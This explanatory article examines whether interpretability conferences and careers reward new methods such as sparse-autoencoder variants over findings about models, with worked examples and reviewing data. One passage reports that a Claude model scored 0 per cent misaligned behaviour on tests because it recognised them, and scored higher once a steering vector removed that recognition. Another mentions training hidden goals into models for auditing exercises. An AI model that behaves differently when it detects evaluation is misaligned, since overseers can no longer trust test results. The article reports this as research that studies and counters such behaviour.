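# Publication incentives and the preference for new methods in AI interpretability research

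## What is the difference between a new interpretability method and a finding about a model?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A network such as a language model learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. Engineers know the network's arithmetic exactly, but as Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explained to a lay audience in 2023, they don't know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

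Some interpretability papers propose a new method for studying the inside of a neural network, while others report a finding about what happens inside a particular one. A number of interpretability researchers complain that the field's conferences, benchmarks and measures of progress favour new methods over findings. Judging that complaint requires a rough idea of what such a method does, and the best-documented example is the sparse autoencoder.

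### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, which successive layers rewrite. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector, or activation for short. In many layers, each number in it is the output of one neuron. Researchers with access to the model can record these numbers, and can set any of them to zero or scale it up to see how the model's output changes.

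Trying to understand a model by working out what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. In an older image model, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an analyst learns very little from seeing one fire.

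The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are present at any moment, a network can represent each concept as its own direction, spread over many neurons, with a little interference. Korean text and HTTP requests seldom appear together, so they can share neurons without interfering much.

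Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons have more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without any crowding of directions.

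### What a decomposition method promises

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. A decomposition method handles the first step by rewriting each activation as a sum of directions, each of which ideally has a single meaning. Older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot find more directions than the layer has dimensions, so they won't work if superposition is real.

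Bricken and colleagues consider a decomposition useful if people can describe when each component is active, each component's effect on later computation fits that description, and the components together account for a good part of what the layer does. Researchers could use such a decomposition to monitor a model for a particular component, change the model's behaviour predictably, or show that the model relied on a certain property of the text to produce an answer. These potential uses explain why so many researchers took up the idea.

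### The basic sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a latent, with its own activation value on each input. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues both applied the technique to language models in 2023. In its plain form it has an encoder, which computes the latents h from the activation x, and a decoder, which computes the rewritten activation x̂ from the latents:

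h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction loss. The other term is a sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its weight λ by hand.

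An invented case with three neurons and four latents shows the mechanics. Suppose the activation on some token is x = (2, 1.96, 2.28), and the latents have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8), (0, 0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0, −0.8). Let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, as Cunningham and colleagues did, with an offset of −0.5 on every latent and none in the decoder. Multiplying x by each direction gives 2, 3, 0.2 and about −3.02. After the offset and the ReLU, the latents are 1.5, 2.5, 0 and 0. The decoder adds 1.5 of the first direction to 2.5 of the next and returns (1.5, 1.5, 2.0), which misses x by a squared error of 0.54. With an offset of −0.1 instead, the encoder lets a third latent through and the copy gets much closer:

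| | Offset −0.5 | Offset −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 1.5, 2.5, 0, 0 | 1.9, 2.9, 0.1, 0 |
| Rewritten activation | (1.5, 1.5, 2.0) | (1.9, 1.82, 2.26) |
| Squared error | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Active latents | 2 | 3 |
| Loss with λ = 1 | 4.54 | 4.93 |
| Loss with λ = 0.2 | 1.34 | 1.01 |

Which version is better depends on the penalty, since a heavy one favours the short description and a light one favours the accurate copy. The penalty also lowers the active latents below the values that would copy x best (1.5 where 2 would be more accurate). Researchers designed several later variants to fix this.

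Real SAEs are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

Researchers usually describe the result with three numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's copy, x̂, preserves. It equals one minus the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. Loss recovered measures how replacing x with x̂ affects the model's predictions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) puts the model's prediction loss after this replacement on a scale where 0 is the loss with the activation deleted and 1 is the loss of the untouched model. If the untouched model has a loss of 3.0, deletion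 raises it to 8.0 and the SAE's copy gives 3.5, the SAE has recovered 90 per cent.

Because λ trades accuracy against sparsity, a single SAE is weak evidence of how good its design is. Researchers instead train a series of SAEs at different values of λ and plot accuracy against L0. The curve of the best reconstruction at each level of sparsity is called the sparsity–fidelity frontier, and a new variant counts as an improvement when its curve lies above the old one. Most of the modifications Karvonen and colleagues list were meant to raise this curve.

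The frontier is an easily measured proxy for interpretability, but at the extreme, a good score no longer means that an SAE is interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could in theory copy every activation perfectly. It would be a lookup table with one entry per activation, and nobody would learn anything from it.

### Method, finding, application

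A *method* is a procedure for examining or decomposing a network that researchers can apply to many networks. A *finding* is a claim about how a particular model or class of models works, and it could turn out to be false. An *application* uses a method or a finding to answer a question or solve a problem that someone posed independently of the method.

A bank might use a language model to draft replies to customers' emails and pass some emails on to human staff. One team changes the sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and trains the new version on this model's activations. At an L0 of 50, explained variance rises from 0.80 to 0.84. The team has produced a method that it could apply to any other model, but it has so far reported nothing about how this one handles an email.

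Another team reports that which emails the model sends to staff depends largely on their length and hardly at all on their content. This is a finding about the model, and it may be wrong. Anyone can test it by padding a trivial email with pleasantries to see whether it reaches staff, or by removing the direction that encodes length and checking whether long emails still do.

Suppose a fraud department wants to catch emails from people who are not the account holder. An engineer trains a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the model's activations, and it catches more impostors than the existing filter without raising more false alarms. This is an application, because the department already had the problem and the engineer needed neither a new method nor a theory of how the model works.

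Published papers mix claims about methods with claims about models. Both kinds can be false, so it helps to ask what a given claim is about. Cunningham and colleagues reported a result about their method when they showed that its latents scored higher on an automated interpretability measure than directions from principal component analysis, though the advantage nearly vanished in the final layer. The same paper describes a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowers the model's prediction of the "s" that tends to follow, which is a modest finding about the model.

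A finding about a model needs more evidence than a readable label on a latent. An SAE learns from activations alone, so its latents could reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in what the model does. Bricken and colleagues therefore checked a latent for Arabic script in several ways. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. When they subtracted the latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar latent (a correlation of 0.91). They also recorded where the latent fails to fire, such as on some occurrences of the Arabic prefix for "the", which a neighbouring latent covers.

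A paper can contain good findings about a model and still be intended as a methods paper. This one studies a single one-layer model carefully, but uses it as a testbed for dictionary learning. Its most important claim, as stated in the paper, is that dictionary learning yields cleaner units than neurons do.

### Four claims inside one complaint

Put precisely, the complaint is that interpretability's institutions reward researchers for new methods more than for findings or applications, and that the field learns less than it could as a result. It bundles together four claims, which need different evidence:

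1. Conferences, journals and the careers that depend on them reward novelty of method.
2. The metrics by which researchers usually compare methods do not track understanding.
3. Researchers seldom reuse the tools that others propose.
4. Different rules for publication and evaluation would do better.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. If the metrics did track understanding, a preference for new methods would do little harm, because a better score would mean a better method, and Sharkey and colleagues hold that the field needs improved techniques as well as more use of existing ones. Whether the preference does harm therefore depends largely on the claim about metrics. Bricken and colleagues gave an early reason for concern in 2023, when they reported that they had looked for a single number to guide their work, as test loss guides most of machine learning, and had found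 nothing satisfactory.

Researchers can also adopt bad metrics without pressure from conferences. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025), says it believes its progress was much slower than it could have been because it judged that work by reconstruction and sparsity frontiers. The team works in an industrial lab and was free to choose its own metrics. Incentives tied to measurable tasks can draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure, a point that *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) traces to Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work in economics. Peer review may strengthen this effect, and Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that papers can be accepted for methodological novelty alone.

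A low rate of reuse means little without a comparison to a similar field, because most tools proposed in a young field are probably abandoned. The claim about better rules could be wrong even if the other three claims are right, since a new rule creates its own incentives.

The critics also disagree about what is missing. Google DeepMind's team wants practical results, and its lead example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a new Anthropic model. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers then subtracted a steering vector, a direction associated with that recognition, from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as anything they got from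 SAEs. The DeepMind team describes the key result as "an application, not about understanding".

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this. It argues that understanding and intervention are judged by separate standards, and that when researchers pursue both, the one with a metric crowds out the other. The two camps are closer than that suggests. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he wants interpretability researchers to do "model biology" and determine whether a model's behaviour should worry anyone, so he is asking for findings. His team also accepts tests of understanding as proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks on today's models where success would count as progress toward a larger goal. In one of the team's examples, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who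 do not know the goal try to extract it.

Still, a paper can explain how a model works without having a practical use, or the reverse. Reviewers who required a practical use would have to reject the Arabic-script result, which solved no existing problem, and those who required an explanation of how the model works would have to reject the Sonnet 4.5 result.

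## How do conferences and careers reward new methods?

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) notes that conference papers carry disproportionate weight in computer science compared with journal articles. A doctoral student's prospects therefore depend a good deal on how a few reviewers judge a paper. Critics of interpretability research believe that these reviewers favour new methods. Experienced researchers have for nearly a decade vouched for a plausible account of how that would happen, but hardly anyone has measured this preference.

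### From submission to acceptance

ICLR 2026 received 19,494 submissions and 75,859 reviews, about four per paper, according to *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026). Reviewers had about three weeks to review all their assigned papers. They scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave it an overall rating from 0 to 10.

In that time, a reviewer can check some claims much better than others. In the bank example from the previous section, the team with a new SAE variant submits a table that shows higher explained variance at an L0 of 50. A reviewer can see within minutes whether the old and new SAEs had the same size and training data, whether the gain holds at other values of L0, and whether a strong competitor is missing. The table also makes the contribution obvious, because the new variant's row has the best number.

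The team that found that email length largely decides which emails reach staff has a harder time convincing reviewers. Long emails may just contain more questions, and removing the length direction may have damaged something else in the model. The team would need another experiment to address each doubt. Even a reviewer who believes the result may call it narrow because it concerns one model at one bank. Reviewers seldom raise that objection to the SAE variant, since anyone could apply it to another model, even if its inventors tried it on only one.

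The fraud department's linear probe beat the existing filter, but linear probes are an old technique, so a reviewer looking for something new in the method will not find it. Orgad and colleagues warn that practical demonstrations like this risk being dismissed as "merely engineering". *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) quotes an ICLR 2026 reviewer who described a paper on 3D object detection in similar terms, calling its contribution "primarily procedural integration of existing components".

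Deadlines matter most to students. Full papers for ICLR 2026 were due on 24 September 2025 and those for ICML on 28 January 2026, eighteen weeks later. A student who starts on an SAE variant after the first deadline can be fairly confident of having a paper by the second, because the code, models and metrics already exist, and if one modification doesn't improve the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, she can try another. She would have less assurance if she were studying why the bank's model forwards certain emails, since she may learn three weeks before the deadline that her explanation is wrong.

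For its 2027 conference, ICLR has limited authors who have never published at a major conference to one submission. A newcomer who has both a variant of a method and a finding ready to submit must now choose between them, and may well choose the one she thinks reviewers prefer. But the limit also removes a reason to write several quick papers, so its net effect is hard to predict.

A mild preference for new methods among reviewers would be enough to decide many papers. ICLR accepted 29 per cent of the 2026 submissions that reached a decision, and many ratings were close to the threshold. *Learning What Evaluators Value* models acceptance as a cutoff on the mean rating, and finds that about 30 per cent of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved by a single rating level. A level is two points, which shifts the mean by half a point when there are four reviewers. Any other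 preference that reviewers share, such as one for clear writing, would be magnified in the same way, and the model doesn't show whether reviewers do prefer new methods.

### The complaint since 2017

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton made an early complaint about these incentives at a NeurIPS symposium on interpretability, in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017). He observed that researchers kept proposing "interpretable" algorithms without defining the word or asking who needed the explanation, sometimes with only an attractive picture as proof. He blamed this on academic careers, which depend on technical work, and on conferences, which would publish a paper with a supposedly interpretable algorithm but not one that examined the foundations of such claims.

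Lipton was reporting his experience and gave no figures on acceptance, hiring or promotion. Part of his complaint is also out of date. He noted that technical conferences rarely published position papers, but NeurIPS and ICML now both have tracks for them. He also complained that the field lacked a clear statement of the problems interpretability should solve, not that it lacked discoveries about models. His account is therefore good evidence that conferences rewarded algorithms, but weaker evidence on whether they neglected such discoveries.

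*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) described a similar surplus of untested methods but explained it differently. One of its examples is saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' learned weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same pictures. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, often produced similar pictures. People notice edges too, so the pictures looked right whether or not they reflected anything in the model.

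Leavitt and Morcos list five obstacles to better work: too few falsifiable hypotheses, the seductive appeal of visualisation, too little verification of methods, too little quantification, and too few controlled experiments with human users. None of the five is about conferences or careers. On their account, researchers could have fooled themselves in these ways under any publication system.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter), also published in 2020, ends with a more direct accusation. It reports an experiment on feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction. The researchers recruited 796 people online, showed them explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. Some participants saw feature importances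 from one of two simple regression models, ridge and lasso, and others saw importances from SHAP, a more elaborate attribution method. A control group saw random numbers in the same format.

| Explanation shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 61.6% |

Dinu and colleagues concluded that the explanations were of marginal use in this task. They went on to accuse their own community of losing its way in a "quest for more complex (and novel) explanation methods", and of "chasing benchmarks of proxy measures", perhaps to justify more funding. The experiment bears on whether explanations help people, and it cannot reveal why researchers built them. SHAP also had the best raw score of the four, which sits a little awkwardly with an attack on complexity. (The raw scores need care, as the control group did better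 than chance with no information at all.)

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers have little reason to demonstrate applications because conferences do not require them and give little credit for them. In mainstream machine learning, they add, a new method has to show gains on established benchmarks, which grew harder over time, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the photographs of ImageNet. Interpretability has no agreed standard to serve as what they call a "forcing function."

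They also concede that the rest of machine learning has the same misaligned incentives. If a field with good benchmarks still under-rewards applications, benchmarks alone cannot fix the problem. Benchmarks push researchers to show that a new method works better than the old ones, but the credit still goes to the new method. Interpretability may therefore have two separate problems. Reviewers may like novelty too much, and they may also be unable to tell whether a new method is an improvement.

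Orgad and colleagues argue from their knowledge of the field and do not compare acceptance rates. They report one figure from reviewing, from a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who objected that the work was not actionable enough. Reviewers at a workshop on that theme had good reason to raise this objection, so the figure is a poor guide to reviewing at the main conferences.

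All of this evidence is testimony from people who know the system from the inside. They have made similar complaints since 2017, which gives their testimony some weight. But they also write position papers and critical studies, which would benefit if conferences valued such work more.

### What conferences ask reviewers to reward

Current reviewer instructions offer little support to critics who say that conferences favor new methods. NeurIPS tells its 2026 reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method", and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. ICML uses almost the same sentence and adds that applying existing ideas to a real-world use case can also make a paper original. ICLR asks reviewers whether a submission contributes new knowledge, and says that a lack of state-of-the-art results is no reason to reject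 it.

The 2026 review form for AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, gives empirical results "similar to baselines" as an example of a contribution that is not significant. A reviewer who took this literally could mark down a paper that carefully shows an interpretability technique does no better than prompting, although many people would want to know that.

Instructions to reviewers are weak evidence of what reviewers do. The organisers repeatedly remind reviewers that originality doesn't require a new method, which suggests that they have met reviewers who think it does. Some details of the guidance also favour methods. The ICLR guide's two example reviews, one leaning toward acceptance and one toward rejection, both concern papers that propose a learning algorithm. ICML describes a "weak accept" as a solid paper with a contribution that others are likely to build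 on. A method that works on any network fits this description more easily than a fact about one model.

NeurIPS (2026) now asks main-track authors to declare a contribution type: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. Reviewers fill in the same form for all submissions but interpret the criteria differently for each type.

The bank's SAE variant would go under General. So would the finding about email length, because no type exists for discoveries about a particular model. The fraud probe looks like a Use-Inspired paper, since it meets a need that existed before the research did. NeurIPS requires that this need come from users outside its own community, which could exclude much interpretability work for AI developers, such as a safety audit of a new language model. If a paper applies existing methods, NeurIPS also wants it to analyse why particular choices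 work, to guide the development of methods. This is reasonable, but it means the fraud team could not simply report that the probe catches more impostors.

The Negative Results type doesn't fit the result of the student whose explanation of the email model turned out to be wrong. A negative result has to contradict something that many people believe, and nobody had a view about the bank's emails. One of NeurIPS's examples for this type is a well-known 2016 paper, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, which argued that the usual explanations of why trained models perform well on new data fail for deep networks. This is plainly a finding, but it concerns deep networks in general, so it doesn't help an author whose reviewers call a result narrow.

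### What the reviews show

ICLR publishes its reviews even for rejected papers, so researchers can study them. Kargaran and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments in more than 74,000 reviews from 2024 and 2025. Reviewers tended to praise highly rated papers for novelty and sound methodology, and to criticise low-rated ones for their writing, experiments and methodological flaws.

Novelty in this sense includes more than new techniques. Among the ICLR 2026 reviews that *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* quotes, one praises a paper for identifying a completely new research problem, and another calls a submission unlike most ICLR papers, especially in its use of historical archives. These examples don't show how often reviewers reward each kind of novelty, and none concerns interpretability.

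The closest thing to a measurement of this reward comes from ICLR, whose reviewers scored "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance" separately in 2022 and 2023. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) collected 6,410 papers with these scores. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) drew two samples from the same years, one split by technical novelty and the other by empirical novelty, each with 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring papers. ICLR had accepted 88 of the 100 papers with high technical novelty, 95 of the 100 with high empirical novelty, and one of the 100 low scorers in each sample.

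Papers with high empirical novelty did at least as well as those with high technical novelty, which suggests that conferences don't reward only new techniques. I would not rely heavily on this comparison. The samples overlap, because many papers scored high on both counts. Each score also combines novelty with significance. The reviewers who gave the scores also recommended acceptance or rejection, so a reviewer who liked a paper may have scored it higher on everything. A new method with an impressive results table could also earn a high empirical score. Papers with high empirical but low technical novelty would be a better test, but these figures do not isolate them.

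In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) studied reviewers' judgements of novelty for 182 ICLR submissions. They call such judgements a "central yet understudied aspect of peer review". Interpretability research still lacks a basic comparison of acceptance rates between papers that introduce methods and papers that report findings.

### Would researchers build methods anyway?

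Even if interpretability researchers produce too many methods, conferences might not be the cause. Anthropic published the methods paper *Towards Monosemanticity* on its own website, where it needed no reviewer's approval. Other companies have also developed new methods, including OpenAI's TopK variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and Google DeepMind's Gated and JumpReLU variants.

This is the best evidence against a purely institutional explanation, but researchers at companies often trained in universities, still submit to conferences and may want an academic job later, so they could have brought the habits of peer review with them. Even if people build methods without pressure from conferences, students who face that pressure may build more.

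Taste may also explain the preference for new methods. Dinu and colleagues included themselves among the researchers pursuing complexity, and Leavitt and Morcos thought that how a method looks could persuade researchers before anyone had tested it. People who enjoy designing clever techniques will keep doing so under most sets of rules.

Researchers also have no ground truth to check a decomposition against, because nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses. But they can measure reconstruction loss immediately and with little computation, which makes it attractive to doctoral students and well-funded laboratories alike.

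A run of new methods can also be a sign of healthy correction. Leavitt and Morcos mention researchers who found flaws in saliency methods and designed more robust ones, in which others then found further flaws. They regard this as ordinary iteration and replication. It would look like a preference for novelty to someone who only counted papers.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could start with ICLR's public archive. People who did not know the acceptance decisions would have to label its interpretability submissions as methods, findings or applications. Researchers could then compare acceptance rates among papers with similar soundness scores. NeurIPS could publish acceptance rates for its new contribution types, but authors choose their own type, and findings papers share a type with most methods papers.

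Acceptance rates can mislead because they leave out papers that researchers decided not to write. Suppose a conference accepts 30 of 100 papers that propose methods and 8 of 20 papers that report findings. Findings seem to have the advantage, at 40 per cent against 30. But if researchers had dropped another 30 findings papers because they correctly expected rejection, the success rate for findings with those papers included would be 8 in 50, or 16 per cent.

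Conference organisers could test whether reviewers favour new methods by randomly assigning each reviewer one of two versions of the same paper, the first presented as a new technique and the second as a discovery made with that technique. If the version about the technique scored higher, reviewers' preferences would be the only plausible reason.

Comparing researchers' conference papers with their informal posts could show whether those preferences also shape what people choose to study. If conferences drive the pattern, findings should make up a larger share of the same people's blog posts than of their papers, whereas the mix should be similar in both places if researchers' own taste drives it.

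Testing the effect of missing ground truth requires a different comparison, with projects where the answer is known because someone planted it. In some projects, for example, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and others try to uncover it. Researchers can then score a method by whether it recovers the goal. If they still spend their time on variants with better reconstruction, missing ground truth is not the main reason for that choice.

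## Why is a new sparse autoencoder variant an easy paper to write?

A researcher designing a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use existing code, models and metrics, and has a list of well-known faults to repair. A paper on a new variant may still take ingenuity, but it is easy in the sense that the work requires few resources and seldom fails.

The best-known variants date from 2024 and early 2025. They are now standard equipment, and researchers build newer variants on top of them.

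### Five repairs to the plain design

In the plain design, the encoder applies ReLU to a latent's raw score, a = W₁x + b₁, to get its final value. Four of the five main variants change this step.

Researchers call the sparsity penalty's downward pull on active latents shrinkage. Suppose a single latent ought to have the value 1, and λ is 1. The loss is then (1 − h)² + h, which is lowest at h = ½, so training settles on half the correct value. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, pointed out that the encoder has two jobs, deciding which latents are active and estimating how strongly. Only the first needs a penalty. Their Gated SAE gives each latent two scores, g and m, which share the same weights apart from a scaling factor and an offset:

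h = m if g > 0 and m > 0, otherwise 0

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the positive g's) + ‖x − x̂(g)‖²

The last term is needed because an on-off gate provides no gradient for training, so g would otherwise never learn which latents help. With it, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained the positive values of g to reconstruct x by themselves, through a frozen copy of the decoder.

In the three-neuron example from the first section, the offset of −0.5 that removed the third latent also lowered the first two. A Gated SAE can apply the offset to g alone. It then keeps the same two latents at their full values of 2 and 3, and the squared error drops from 0.54 to 0.04.

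Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with plain SAEs on three models, from a one-layer network up to Gemma-7B. They gave the plain SAEs 50 per cent more latents to offset the extra computation needed to train Gated SAEs. The Gated SAEs had a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity at every site tested, and typically needed about half as many active latents for similar fidelity. However, a small double-blind study with expert raters did not establish that either kind of latent was easier to interpret.

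OpenAI's TopK variant removes the penalty altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept the k largest scores on each token and set the rest to zero:

h = TopK(a)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

With k = 2, the example again gives 2 and 3. TopK also lets researchers choose L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Gao and colleagues listed "simpler model comparison and rapid iteration" among the benefits, so TopK made later variants easier to test. They also reduced the number of dead latents, which stop activating during training and waste capacity. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents died. Starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that reactivates dead latents cut this to 7 per cent, even in an SAE with 16 million latents.

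On GPT-2 small, TopK had a better frontier than the plain SAE and roughly matched the Gated one. Gao and colleagues wrote that this frontier was not the end goal, and they tested other qualities, such as whether any single latent could perform one of 61 known classification tasks. They also showed that loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. Their largest SAE scored 98.2 per cent on this metric for GPT-4, but with the SAE's reconstructed activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

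SAE variants with a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity attract users. *Llama Scope* (2024), a large set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, uses TopK, and its stated reasons include results on "canonical metrics such as the sparsity-fidelity trade-off".

TopK has a rigidity of its own, since it spends the same number of latents on a comma as on a technical term. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and other Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each latent a learned threshold θ:

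hᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

The penalty causes no shrinkage because it counts active latents and ignores their size. But the count changes in jumps, so training has to use a smooth approximation of its gradient. The original paper reported better reconstruction than Gated and TopK SAEs at equal sparsity on Gemma 2 9B, with no loss of interpretability in human and automated ratings.

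Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, made TopK flexible in a different way. For a batch of B tokens, BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest scores, whichever tokens they belong to. Suppose a second token in the example has scores of 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 and −2.04, and k is 2. TopK has to drop the 2.2, and the total squared error over both tokens is 4.88. BatchTopK keeps three latents on the second token and only one on the first, which lowers the total to 4.04 with the same average L0. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK, and about as well as JumpReLU. They claimed it was more convenient than JumpReLU because nobody has to search for the right penalty.

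After training, these four designs can all amount to keeping the scores that exceed a threshold, and they differ mainly in how training arrives at the weights. BatchTopK normally replaces the batch with a fixed threshold once training is over, as the equations in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) show, and this makes it equivalent to a JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that their Gated encoder is also equivalent to a JumpReLU. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes switching a TopK SAE trained on GPT-4o to a JumpReLU after training, so that each latent's value no longer depended on the others.

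Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, repair a fault that reconstruction does not reveal. Sparsity rewards an SAE for describing a token with one latent where two would be more natural. A latent for words that begin with S may stay silent on "snake", because a separate latent for "snake" already covers the first letter. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it makes the general latent's label unreliable. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation several times, each time with a longer stretch of its dictionary:

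loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the first few latents and x̂ₙ uses all of them. The loss also includes whatever sparsity rule the SAE has. The early latents have to reconstruct the input reasonably well on their own, which pushes them towards general concepts. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained a Matryoshka SAE for comparison in *ClasSAE*. Its first stretch of latents is 1/64 of the dictionary, and each later stretch is twice as long as the one before.

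The original Matryoshka paper reported less feature absorption and better results at isolating and removing concepts, but slightly worse reconstruction. ICML accepted it in 2025. A variant can therefore be published without beating earlier ones on the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity, though this paper still introduced a new method.

### The recurring template

Most of these papers follow the same routine. The researchers change one component of the SAE and train the new version on a small open model such as GPT-2 small, Pythia or Gemma. They compare it with older designs at matched L0 and plot the frontier between sparsity and reconstruction. Then they check interpretability, often only to show that it has not got worse.

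The last step may use human raters, as in the Gated study, or an automated score. Commonly, one language model writes a description of a latent, another uses it to predict where the latent fires, and the score measures how well the predictions match the latent's actual activations. Gao and colleagues noted that an overly broad description can still score well, such as one that covers every use of "stop" for a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop".

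A sparse autoencoder has many components that researchers can change. The three 2026 papers discussed below together mention more than ten earlier modifications, including some that this section has not covered, such as ProLU, Top-AFA, Archetypal SAEs and p-annealing. Many of these can also be combined, and each combination could be a new paper.

### A variant paper from 2026 in detail

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) follows the template closely. Naiyu Yin and Yue Yu posted the first version in June 2026, and two mathematicians joined them for a second version with more theory. It includes a statement under ICLR 2027's policy on the use of AI, which suggests they wrote it with that conference in mind.

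Earlier designers chose the curve that turns raw scores into latents by hand. Yin and colleagues let training choose it from a flexible family, the rational functions, which are ratios of two polynomials:

h = C₂ · max(0, P(a/C₁) / Q(a/C₁))

P has degree 9 and ten trainable coefficients. Q has degree 8 and eight trainable coefficients, and its form keeps it at 1 or above so that the formula never divides by zero. With the two scales, C₁ and C₂, the change adds 20 numbers to the SAE. An SAE with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160m's 768-dimensional activations already has about 25 million weights.

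The researchers copied the weights of released SAEs, many of them from SAEBench, rather than training their own from scratch. They then set the rational function to approximate the old activation and fine-tuned everything on about 20 million tokens, roughly 4 per cent of the original training budget. Each run took about 4 to 25 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Matching L0 sometimes required up to three more runs, so the worst case was about an hour and a half.

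The project was also unlikely to fail. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the plain SAE, and if P(t) = t and Q(t) = 1, the new activation is exactly ReLU. Yin and colleagues prove that the best Rational SAE therefore cannot be worse than the best plain one at the same L0. The student who studies why the bank's model forwards certain emails has no such guarantee.

The theory needs stronger assumptions for JumpReLU and TopK. Yin and colleagues argue that a better curve reduces the error by an amount proportional to k, while replacing TopK's strict selection with a threshold adds error that grows only with the square root of k. The reduction therefore exceeds the added error when k is large enough, but they cannot say how large k must be because the constants depend on the SAE.

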